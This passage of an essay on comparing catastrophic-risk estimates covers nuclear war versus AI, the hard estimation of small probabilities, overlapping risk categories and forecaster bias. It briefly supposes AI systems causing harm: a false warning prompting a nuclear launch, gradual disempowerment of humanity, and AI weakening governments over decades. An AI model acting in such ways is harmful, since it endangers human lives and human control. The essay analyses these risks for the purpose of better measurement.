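The nuclear figure works out to about 1 in 390 a year, so nuclear war now looks more than twice as likely. This comparison is also misleading, because the nuclear figure is for a war that kills 10 million people and the other is for a permanent loss of humanity's future.

A constant rate also describes AI risk poorly. The danger from asteroids will be about the same in 2090 as it is this year, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that today's AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control, as Axios notes. Most of the risk in Ord's 10% estimate must therefore fall in later years. People could still reduce that risk before then, whereas a nuclear war could start today.

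Small probabilities are especially hard to estimate. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear strike on London during the following month, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to the format, but the researchers had not tested this.

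The categories also overlap. If an AI system gave a false warning and a president launched nuclear weapons in response, the war would belong to both the nuclear and AI categories, and adding their separate estimates would count it twice. Measuring how much danger AI adds requires estimating how much more likely nuclear war is with AI than without it.

Forecasters in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for disease and nuclear war, so a forecaster's general pessimism or optimism may account for part of every figure. This is less of a problem when comparing one person's estimates for several dangers than when comparing Ord's figure for AI with another person's figure for nuclear war.

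The slow routes are the hardest to compare with the others because the tournament's definitions left most of them out. If people permanently lost their influence but nobody died, that would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction under those definitions. Grace and colleagues included disempowerment but combined it with extinction, so their figures do not show how much risk the researchers attributed to each.

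Accumulated harm could also be attributed to the wrong cause. Suppose AI weakened governments over 30 years, and a natural disease then killed a billion people because governments could no longer contain it. The tournament's organisers would probably record this as a natural pandemic, and a forecaster who had given AI a 0% chance of causing a catastrophe would appear to have been right.
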